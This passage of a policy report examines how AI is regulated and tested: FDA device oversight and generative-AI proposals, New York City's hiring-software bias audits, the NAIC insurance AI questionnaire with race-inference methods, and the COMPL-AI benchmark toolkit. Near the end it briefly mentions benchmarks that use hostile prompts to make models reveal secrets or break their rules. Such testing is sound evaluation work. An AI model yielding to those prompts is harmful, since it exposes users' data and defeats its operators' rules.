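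The FDA has not yet said what monitoring it expects. It requested comments, due by 1 December 2025, on which metrics, tools and data sources hospitals and companies use, and what should trigger a closer look. A broader 67-page guidance document (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*) on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The only new draft on the agency's priority lists concerns generative AI, so separate guidance on measuring real-world performance does not appear to be close.

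### Devices that generate text

Software that checks for collapsed lungs gives one of two answers, which a tester can mark as right or wrong, whereas a system that converses with patients can receive and answer countless different questions, each in many ways. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but no generative ones.

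Two manufacturers have made a general technology testable by restricting what it can do. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a product that FDA cleared through the 510(k) route. It derives from a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, but its task is to find and locate specific abnormalities. The consultancy Innolitics points to another cleared product, from UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

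In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices without such restrictions. It proposes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper suggests assessing these devices somewhat like doctors, who also qualify without facing every possible case. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks from ten areas on the finished product. These areas include recognising emergencies, calculating doses, answering reworded questions consistently and performing equally well for people with different accents.

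Clinical checks would follow, with more rigour for riskier devices. The least demanding check tests the device on records of past patients. In "shadow deployment", the device runs in a real clinic, but its output is hidden from the people providing care. Other checks can use actors as patients or have clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study.

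This would produce far more relevant evidence than a general medical exam for language models, but it does not set a pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the paper for not explaining how to derive acceptance criteria. One idea in it is to compare the device with a median clinician. That sounds reasonable for routine advice, but patients might expect better than the median when the device has to recognise a heart attack.

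FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for this exchange, argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. Monitoring can catch some of these failures, but it often doesn't detect missed diagnoses, and patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The exchange seems defensible where errors show up quickly and do little harm, but much less so where they surface years later. The paper has received more than 500 comments with conflicting views, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

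The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been trying out test methods on real products in its AI Airlock, a regulatory "sandbox" launched in 2024 in which companies and the regulator examine a product together. Taking part does not amount to approval. The pilot included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors hospitals' AI systems for drift, and two generative systems. Philips's system drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, and Automedica's uses national guidelines to answer clinicians' questions.

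The two generative products need different tests. An assessor can test Automedica's product by comparing each statement it produces with the guideline and counting those that have no basis in it. A radiology conclusion has no single correct wording, so an assessor has to decide whether a missing detail would have changed the patient's treatment, and two radiologists may disagree about that. The trials have not led to settled rules. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

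### Should other regulators copy this?

Michelle Tarver, head of FDA's device centre, hopes its approach to generative AI can become "a potential model for regulators around the world" (FDA, 2026). There is a good case for copying parts of the existing system. A stated intended use gives testers something definite to test, and change control plans set pass marks before the results are known. Because FDA publishes its summaries and recalls, researchers independent of the manufacturers have been able to count the missing figures and the failures. Nobody could repeat these studies for hiring software, because no comparable public files exist.

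The 510(k) route is less suitable for other countries to adopt. It suits a product that closely resembles a well-tested one, but a regulator new to AI has few well-tested products to use for comparison.

The opposing view is that device regulation works only for narrow systems. The law firm Covington (2026) expects traditional device concepts to be hard to apply to generative systems, and the FDA's search for a new approach supports this. Splitting a general system into narrow functions, each with its own test, can help, as the chest X-ray product shows. But patients can still use a system outside its tested function, for example by describing chest pain to a chatbot meant for medication reminders.

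Testing software this way also requires a means of checking its answers. A doctor can order a CT scan to find out whether the software missed a collapsed lung. Hiring software is harder to test, even though its task is narrow and its answer is simple, because an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

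## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on counting the people hiring software rejects, which an employer can do without knowing who would have done the job well. Since 5 July 2023, employers in the city may use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has compared its results for people of each sex and race within the past year. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Unlike the EU, the city also prescribes the formula auditors must use.

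### Who has to audit what

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The audit must include a test for "disparate impact", a difference in outcomes between groups that can arise without any intent to discriminate. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details.

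The duty falls on the deployer (the employer or employment agency), although most employers lease their software from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, the auditor must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The employer publishes a summary of the results on its website and notifies applicants at least ten business days before using the software. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

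### Selection rates and impact ratios

Some software sorts applicants into those who advance and those who do not. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance, and then the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for each race or ethnicity and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's numbers.

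US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under this "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 0.84 is acceptable, while a ratio of 0.79 calls for a closer look. The federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not require software to meet the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. One of the city's sample tables includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. In Illinois, by contrast, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

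The sample table also shows that a ratio may be based on very few people. Only 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) scored well, compared with 75% in the two highest-scoring groups, one of which had four members. Even if software treats men and women identically and advances 46% of applicants on average, an audit of 100 men and 100 women will, by chance, give one sex a ratio below 0.8 about one time in seven.

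Other software gives each applicant a score. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants in the sample. But few employers invite exactly the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. Before the rule was final, Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, warned the city of a related weakness in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. It said that scores clustered around two peaks can make the metric misleading.

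### Bad software can have perfect ratios

Neither ratio measures whether the software selects qualified applicants. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are qualified. Software that advances the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women has an impact ratio of 1.00 but rejects every qualified woman. Software that selects applicants at random will also have a ratio close to 1.00, given enough applicants.

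A low ratio can also come from a sensible criterion. If a hospital needs licensed nurses, and 80% of the women who apply have a licence but only 50% of the men, software that only checks licences gives men a ratio of 0.63. An auditor has to know what the job requires to interpret that figure, but the prescribed calculations don't include job requirements. The audit is cheap because nobody has to judge who was qualified, but its result cannot support a claim that the software is accurate or relevant to the job.

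The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not other grounds on which employers discriminate, such as age, disability and pregnancy. The statute lets auditors cover more grounds, but almost none did in the audits collected for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

### When applicants don't state their sex or race

Many applicants leave the demographic questions blank. The auditor excludes these applicants from the ratios and reports how many there were. In the example above, suppose the software also rejected 40 applicants whose sex is unknown. The published ratio would still be 0.84, but the true ratio would depend on how many of those 40 were men and how many were women.

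| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 men | 36% | 42% | 0.85 (men) |
| 20 men, 20 women | 42% | 35% | 0.84 (women) |
| 17 men, 23 women | 43% | 34% | just under 0.80 (women) |
| 40 women | 50% | 30% | 0.60 (women) |

A slight majority of women among the 40 is therefore enough to push the ratio below four-fifths. Readers of a real audit know even less, because the city does not require the summary to state how many of the unrecorded applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculate limits for this situation. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's true selection rate lies between

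*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unrecorded applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit that all of them did. For the women in the example, the limits are 42/140 = 30% and 82/140 = 59%. Dividing these by the men's selection rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.17.

### What 116 audits contained

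Gerchick and her five co-authors, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so they used search engines, checked auditors' websites and employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and compared their list with those of other researchers. The work took hundreds of hours. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They dropped one report that disappeared before they had saved it.

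They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where stated, one type of job. None dealt only with promotions.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with no race or sex recorded for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which the city requires | 86% |
| Audits that did not identify the job | 62% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
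| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. The researchers treated each breakdown in an audit as a separate set of results, and 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets with low ratios showed no clear pattern. Because some groups are small, an isolated low ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias.

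The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Some did because some auditors chose a different comparison group. Even a simple formula therefore needs detailed instructions for auditors to apply it consistently.

Missing data made the results much less certain. Most published ratios were above 0.8, but in audits that disclosed the number of applicants whose sex or race was not recorded, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues consider that worst case unlikely. If those applicants instead had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, 28% of ratios could have been below 0.8. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth without guessing applicants' race from their names and addresses.

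### Numbers that outsiders cannot check

The published summary contains totals but not the records behind them, so a reader cannot recalculate the results from individual applications. In some audits, the reported selection rate did not match the applicant numbers in the same table. Rounding could explain some of these mismatches, but not all.

The source of the data is often just as unclear. About 75% of the reports used historical data (records of real applicants), which the city allows auditors to pool from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributes its own records or has never used the software.

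Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer has 450 male and 450 female applicants, and half of each group advances. At a second employer using the same software, 25 of 50 men advance but only 10 of 50 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40. In the pooled data, 250 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women advance, so both employers can publish a ratio of 0.94.

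Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", results that appeared more than once without explanation, sometimes in reports from different employers. All were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one of these concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling might explain the duplicates, but readers could not confirm this.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the city permits when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase its rule does not define. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores produce similar rates for every group regardless of how the software treats applicants. For the remaining 9% of reports, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor used.

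Companies still drew conclusions from audits with these weaknesses. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit used only test data.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

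An employer that bases its decisions 40% on the software's score, 30% on a written test and 30% on a recruiter's rating needs an audit, because the score has the greatest weight. On a literal reading of the rule, an employer that uses the same software but gives the score and the recruiter's rating 50% each needs no audit, even though the score counts for more than it does at the first employer. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and an employer can change them without telling anyone.

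Within months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers call the result "null compliance", because the absence of an audit does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, might have posted the audit where the students did not find it, or might have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

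The last possibility makes financial sense for some employers. At the maximum fine, one violation a day costs $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence that is otherwise hard to get. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall. Of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. This is consistent with the later finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because a report with 30 ratios is included in that 53% even if only one of them is low.

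### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, gives a fuller account. DCI, the auditor behind the silent duplicates, also sells audits under the law.

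The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. According to DLA Piper, city officials had not used their own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. The city might have rejected some of the 17 after a full investigation. But the comparison did not cover employers that had published no audits, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had.

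The city relied mainly on complaints, which often failed to reach the right department. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they do not know that software assessed them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for more than a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first point is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and misses most of them will see little evidence of non-compliance even if it is widespread. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations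 of the software. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees.

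With more staff, the city could check whether audits exist and follow its rule, and could ask employers how much weight they give to the software's scores. But an audit can fully comply and still use data pooled from several employers, omit applicants whose race or sex is unrecorded from its ratios, and include no test of the software's accuracy.

### A first public record, and how to improve it

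Despite its faults, Local Law 144 produced the first public record of bias audits of hiring software. Before it, outsiders had almost no figures on how these products treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the audits into an open dataset, and they could identify the missing data and doubtful methods only because the law had forced some employers to publish. No equivalent record exists for human recruiters. One commenter on the draft rule argued that traditional hiring is worse, because a recruiter may reject a CV after ten seconds without recording a reason.

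Published audits would be more useful if they were easier to find and compare. Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations for future laws include requiring employers to submit audits to a central public repository, preserve old ones and use a standard machine-readable format that includes the software's version and the dates of the data. Auditors would have more access to the software, examine more protected groups, explain how they combined data, measure disparities at every possible cut-off score and follow published guidelines for reaching an overall verdict. Each report would name the people responsible for acting on it.

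One of the easiest improvements is to report more about missing data. The researchers want auditors to publish upper and lower limits for each ratio, along with the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. In the example with 40 unrecorded applicants, readers would learn that none of the 40 advanced. If the men's rate stays at 50%, this narrows the possible range of the women's ratio from 0.60–1.17 to 0.60–0.84.

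The last recommendation is to make penalties visible and require audits to be registered before an employer uses the software. Registration would expose late or missing audits, but only among employers that accept that the law covers them. A city could close that gap by requiring large employers to declare all their hiring software, including any they consider exempt, and how much weight they give its output.

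Finding out whether the software rejects qualified people would still take a separate accuracy test, with recruiters' judgements for comparison.

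## The questionnaire US insurance regulators use to examine AI

US insurers use AI to set prices, choose whom to cover and sort claims. States regulate insurance, and a state's insurance department can demand files from an insurer it examines. In a market conduct examination, the department checks how the insurer treats its customers, for example whether it pays valid claims. In a financial examination, the department checks whether the insurer has the money to pay claims.

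The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has written a questionnaire to help examiners with AI. Twelve states tried it out from March to September 2026. Regulators first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool but had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement by August, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The insurer answers questions and hands over documents, and the questionnaire includes no software or tests.

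### The four exhibits

The details below come from version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which went out for comment in September. Later versions may differ.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A: extent of use | Number of AI systems in each area, such as underwriting or claims; number of models that affect consumers directly or have a material financial impact; a list of models with the risk of each |
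| B: governance | The company's written programme for AI, the board's role, how staff test models, whether the testers are independent of the developers, and how the company oversees vendors |
| C: high-risk models | For each model: name, version, purpose, developer, limitations, how the company tests it for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, the date of the last test, and any regulatory action over its use |
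| D: data | Which of 25 kinds of data the model uses, from driving behaviour to voice analysis, and which vendor supplies them |

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. Otherwise, the answers help the examiner identify the insurer's risks and decide which further checks to make, when and how thoroughly. For example, if an insurer reports that a new model settles injury claims without human involvement, the examiner might review more injury claims than planned.

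The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it could leave its pricing model out of Exhibit C by rating the model as moderate. The examiner can partly guard against this, because the list of models in Exhibit A must give each model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, and the examiner can ask how the insurer arrived at it.

### What the answers would show about a pricing model

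In an invented example, a car insurer sets prices with a generalised linear model (GLM), a statistical formula that insurers used long before the current interest in AI. This one multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic of the driver. With a base price of $800, a factor of 1.5 for drivers under 25, 0.9 for low mileage and 1.25 for a certain ZIP code, a young driver there pays

800 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.25 = $1,350

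| Subject | What the insurer answers | What someone would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, in use since January | Whether version 3.1 produced the prices that customers paid |
| Data | ZIP code, mileage, an insurance score from a vendor; not race | Whether the ZIP code or the score acts as a substitute for race |
| Accuracy | Validated before release, last tested in May | Whether drivers in each ZIP code cost as much as the model predicts |
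| Drift | Staff review a dashboard every quarter | Whether the predictions have worsened, and whether anyone acted on it |
| Vendor | Name of the company that supplies the score | Whether the scores contain errors |

An examiner can find some problems from the answers alone, without any statistics, such as a model that nobody has tested since 2023 or an insurer that cannot name the supplier of its scores. But an insurer can give good answers and still use a bad model.

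Life insurers wanted regulators to leave GLMs out of the questionnaire because their workings are transparent. Anyone can read the factor of 1.25 in the formula, but that does not show whether drivers in that ZIP code actually cost 25% more. The insurers also cited an analysis by the EU's insurance authority, which found that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices. Since the questionnaire is about governance, that finding is a better argument for including GLMs than for leaving them out. Regulators kept GLMs but put them in separate columns, so an examiner can set them aside.

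### A trial of the questions

NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the February plan for the pilot, named ten states, and California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot aimed to find out whether the tool helps insurers explain how they govern AI and helps regulators understand them, and what training regulators need. It was therefore designed to test the questionnaire rather than how well insurers' AI works. States chose companies by market share, type of insurance and expected reliance on AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so even a full set of answers would not describe the average insurer.

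NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of papers for a meeting on 31 August, reports that some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry. By June, at least one state had reached Exhibit C, and others had not yet sent anything. Regulators in the pilot praised their cooperation and the freedom to adapt the questions to each company. That freedom also makes the answers harder to combine nationally.

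The results NAIC has published concern the questionnaire's wording. Companies could not tell whether some questions were about a model or the whole system around it, or how large an effect had to be to count as "material". Version 5.0 defines these terms, although an insurer may still use its own materiality threshold if it explains the choice. The new version also asks insurers for the document and page that support each answer on the governance checklist, so examiners can check the answers. NAIC's public updates on the pilot do not include the number of models insurers reported or the number of problems examiners found.

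Version 6.0 was scheduled for release for comment in October, and version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's national meeting in November. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reported in February that the questionnaire would remain optional for regulators, so adoption would not oblige any state to use it. States also continue to make their own inquiries. In November, California, one of the pilot states, announced its own survey of how insurers use and govern AI, with answers due by 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

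### What insurers objected to

The most persistent objection came from the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association whose members hold 93% of the industry's assets. Writing for the association in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) asked regulators to remove all of Exhibit D, which covers data, because they considered it too broad and too burdensome. The association repeated the request in July 2026. Another commenter pointed out that insurers often cannot find out what data went into the general-purpose models they buy. This objection is fair for a chatbot built on another company's language model but weak for a pricing model, because an insurer has to know the inputs to quote a price. Regulators kept the exhibit, removed one column and told examiners to adapt it to the type of insurance.

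Insurers also worried about confidentiality, since their answers could reveal trade secrets or help someone sue. Version 5.0 says the information will be kept confidential under the requesting state's law, and tells examiners to cite that law. The life insurers had wanted participation to be voluntary and free of penalties, but *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide for companies from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warned that some states could make it mandatory. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from studying the answers as they studied New York's published bias audits.

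A third complaint was overlap. The life insurers wanted separate tools for market conduct and financial examinations, which have different purposes and legal powers. According to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting, published by NAIC (2026), one regulator replied that financial risk is inseparable from harm to consumers. Miguel Romero, of NAIC's staff, said the drafters had kept a single tool because regulators lack resources, and that the responsible committees might split it later. Insurers that operate in many states also feared having to answer the same questions repeatedly. The pilot states coordinated their requests to companies in the same group, and an insurer may refer an examiner to earlier answers, though the examiner does not have to accept them.

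Before the pilot began, *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) reported that consumer advocates had also criticized NAIC's approach to AI, calling it "devoid of any guidance". The questionnaire has since given examiners many questions to ask, but it does not specify which test result would be unacceptable.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan. In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should validate these models. Validators were to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They were not to have built the model or have a stake in the result, and they were to have enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed.

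Suppose the car insurer's model predicted 500 claims last year from 10,000 policies in the ZIP code with the factor of 1.25, and customers made 400. If the model were right, the number of claims would typically differ from 500 by about √500, or 22. The shortfall of 100 is more than four times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the average claim cost what the model predicted, the factor should be about 1.00, and the young driver should pay $1,080 instead of $1,350.

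The insurer's overall figures could hide this error. If the model predicted 100 claims too few in another ZIP code, the two errors would cancel out in the total, but drivers in one ZIP code would still subsidise those in the other. Small groups are a problem here too. With 100 policies, the model would predict five claims, and if there were only four, the difference could easily be chance.

A validator can also build a challenger, a second model that predicts the same outcomes by a different method. If the challenger gives the ZIP code a factor of 1.02, the validator can start investigating that ZIP code's factor without waiting for a year of claims. The disagreement does not show which model is right, and if both learned from the same faulty data, they can agree and still be wrong.

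These methods require outcome data, which some businesses get late or only in part. A life insurer may wait decades for most of its claims. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Generative AI fits this approach less well. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, but a system that summarises claims files for staff produces text. Validators also cannot check a summary against later events. They can instead have experienced staff compare a random sample of summaries with the files and count the serious omissions.

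The validator would have to repeat this check whenever the vendor updates the model, and sometimes even when the model hasn't changed. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave NAIC's working group an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. When its testers let models use 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million on simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by 59% without any retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving the way a company deploys it.

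### Inferring race from a name and address

Comparing predictions with claims shows whether prices match costs, but not how customers of different races fare. Insurers usually do not record race. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would require life insurers to test for such racial discrimination by estimating each applicant's race.

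The estimate starts with the surname. US census figures show how people with each common surname describe their race. The address then adjusts these shares. For surname *s*, neighbourhood *g* and racial group *r*, the probability is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*k* | *s*) × P(*g* | *k*)

P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the neighbourhood. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The table shows the calculation for an invented applicant.

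| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members per 100,000 nationally who live in the neighbourhood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but adding the address reverses this estimate. Colorado's version also uses the first name, which adds one more factor to each product. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are spread evenly across neighbourhoods. This assumption fails when, for instance, recent immigrants with distinctive surnames settle close together.

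An insurer that labels this applicant Black has a 40% chance of being wrong. Such an estimate is far too unreliable for a decision about one person, but the draft uses it only to compare groups. Life insurers would compare approval rates after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. Insurers that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have to look for the data responsible. A similar 5% limit applies to premiums.

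Wrong labels can push a real gap below that limit. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants, a gap of eight points. Of the applicants it labels Black, 70% are Black and 30% white; of those it labels white, 90% are white and 10% Black. The measured approval rates are then

- labelled Black: 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 90% = 84.4%
- labelled white: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 82% = 89.2%

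The measured gap is 4.8 points, so the insurer would not have to investigate. The formula's mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. If Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods are healthier than average and the formula labels them white, the applicants it labels Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole.

An insurer could measure these errors by asking a random sample of customers to state their race. In the example, it would learn that its labels shrink the gap to 60% of its true size (70% − 10%). Dividing 4.8 by 0.6 recovers the true gap of eight points. This correction works only if the wrongly labelled applicants resemble the rest of their group.

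The 2021 law is binding, but insurers do not have to apply the draft test or its five-point limit. As with New York's impact ratios, a gap would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfair treatment. But the draft defines a calculation and sets a number that triggers action, which NAIC's questionnaire does not.

### What a department without data scientists could do

A questionnaire can establish which models an insurer uses, who is responsible for them and what the insurer claims to have tested. Even if the examiner cannot judge these claims, they have some value when they are specific enough to check later. For example, an insurer that writes "last tested in May" has to be able to produce that test.

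Policies are weaker evidence. Imsirovic told regulators that two companies with the same policy can govern AI very differently in practice, and that a dashboard proves little if it never leads to any change. He would ask for an example in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. A generalist examiner can do the same with the pricing model by asking for the last three warnings from the dashboard and what staff did about each. Imsirovic added that most insurers are keen to describe how AI will improve their work, but he had not seen much documentation of how they govern it.

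Examiners could also go beyond reviewing documents without learning to build models. They could require a spreadsheet that lists the number of policies, predicted claims and actual claims for each ZIP code. Dividing predicted by actual claims is enough to find a ZIP code with 500 predicted claims and 400 actual ones, although someone should check a sample of rows against the claims files. Examiners could also request quotes for 200 pairs of invented drivers who differ only in their address. This would show how much the address affects the price, but not whether the difference is justified.

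Harder questions, such as whether the vendor's score acts as a substitute for race, need a statistician. A department may not have to employ one, because state examination laws commonly let regulators hire outside specialists at the insurer's expense. Several states could also share the cost of testing a score that many insurers buy from the same vendor, as long as each state checks that the test cases resemble its own drivers.

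At least one pilot state wants to move in this direction. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). For the pricing model, such a rule would need to define how far actual claims may fall short of predictions before the insurer has to correct the price. Otherwise the insurer could test every month, find the same shortfall of 100 claims and leave the factor at 1.25.

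## Open-source toolkits that turn legal requirements into tests

The insurance questionnaire contains no tests, so regulators who use it still need a way to measure how a model behaves. Several public toolkits provide one. Anyone can download them, connect them to an AI model and run the same tests. Because the code is open, outsiders can also check how the software calculates each score, but it is much less clear how a score relates to a legal duty.

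### From the AI Act to a score of 0.84

COMPL-AI has the closest link to a law. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, searched the EU's AI Act for duties that they could measure on a large language model. They grouped these duties under the six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, translated them into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each. They then tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its score for "technical robustness and safety" comes about as follows:

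1. The researchers derive three requirements from the Act: robustness, resistance to cyberattacks, and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). Corrigibility gets no score, because they found no clear technical definition or benchmark for it.
2. They run the five robustness benchmarks in the table below. The average score is 0.90.
3. They run two benchmarks for cyberattacks, in which hostile prompts try to make the model reveal secrets or break its rules. The scores are 0.66 and 0.88, with an average of 0.77.
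4. They average 0.90 and 0.77, which gives 0.83 for the principle.

| Robustness benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | Whether spelling errors, dialect or paraphrasing affect results on a general-knowledge quiz | 1.00 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Whether the model notices small changes to a text that alter the right answer | 0.87 |
| IMDB contrast set | The same, for judging whether film reviews are positive | 0.99 |
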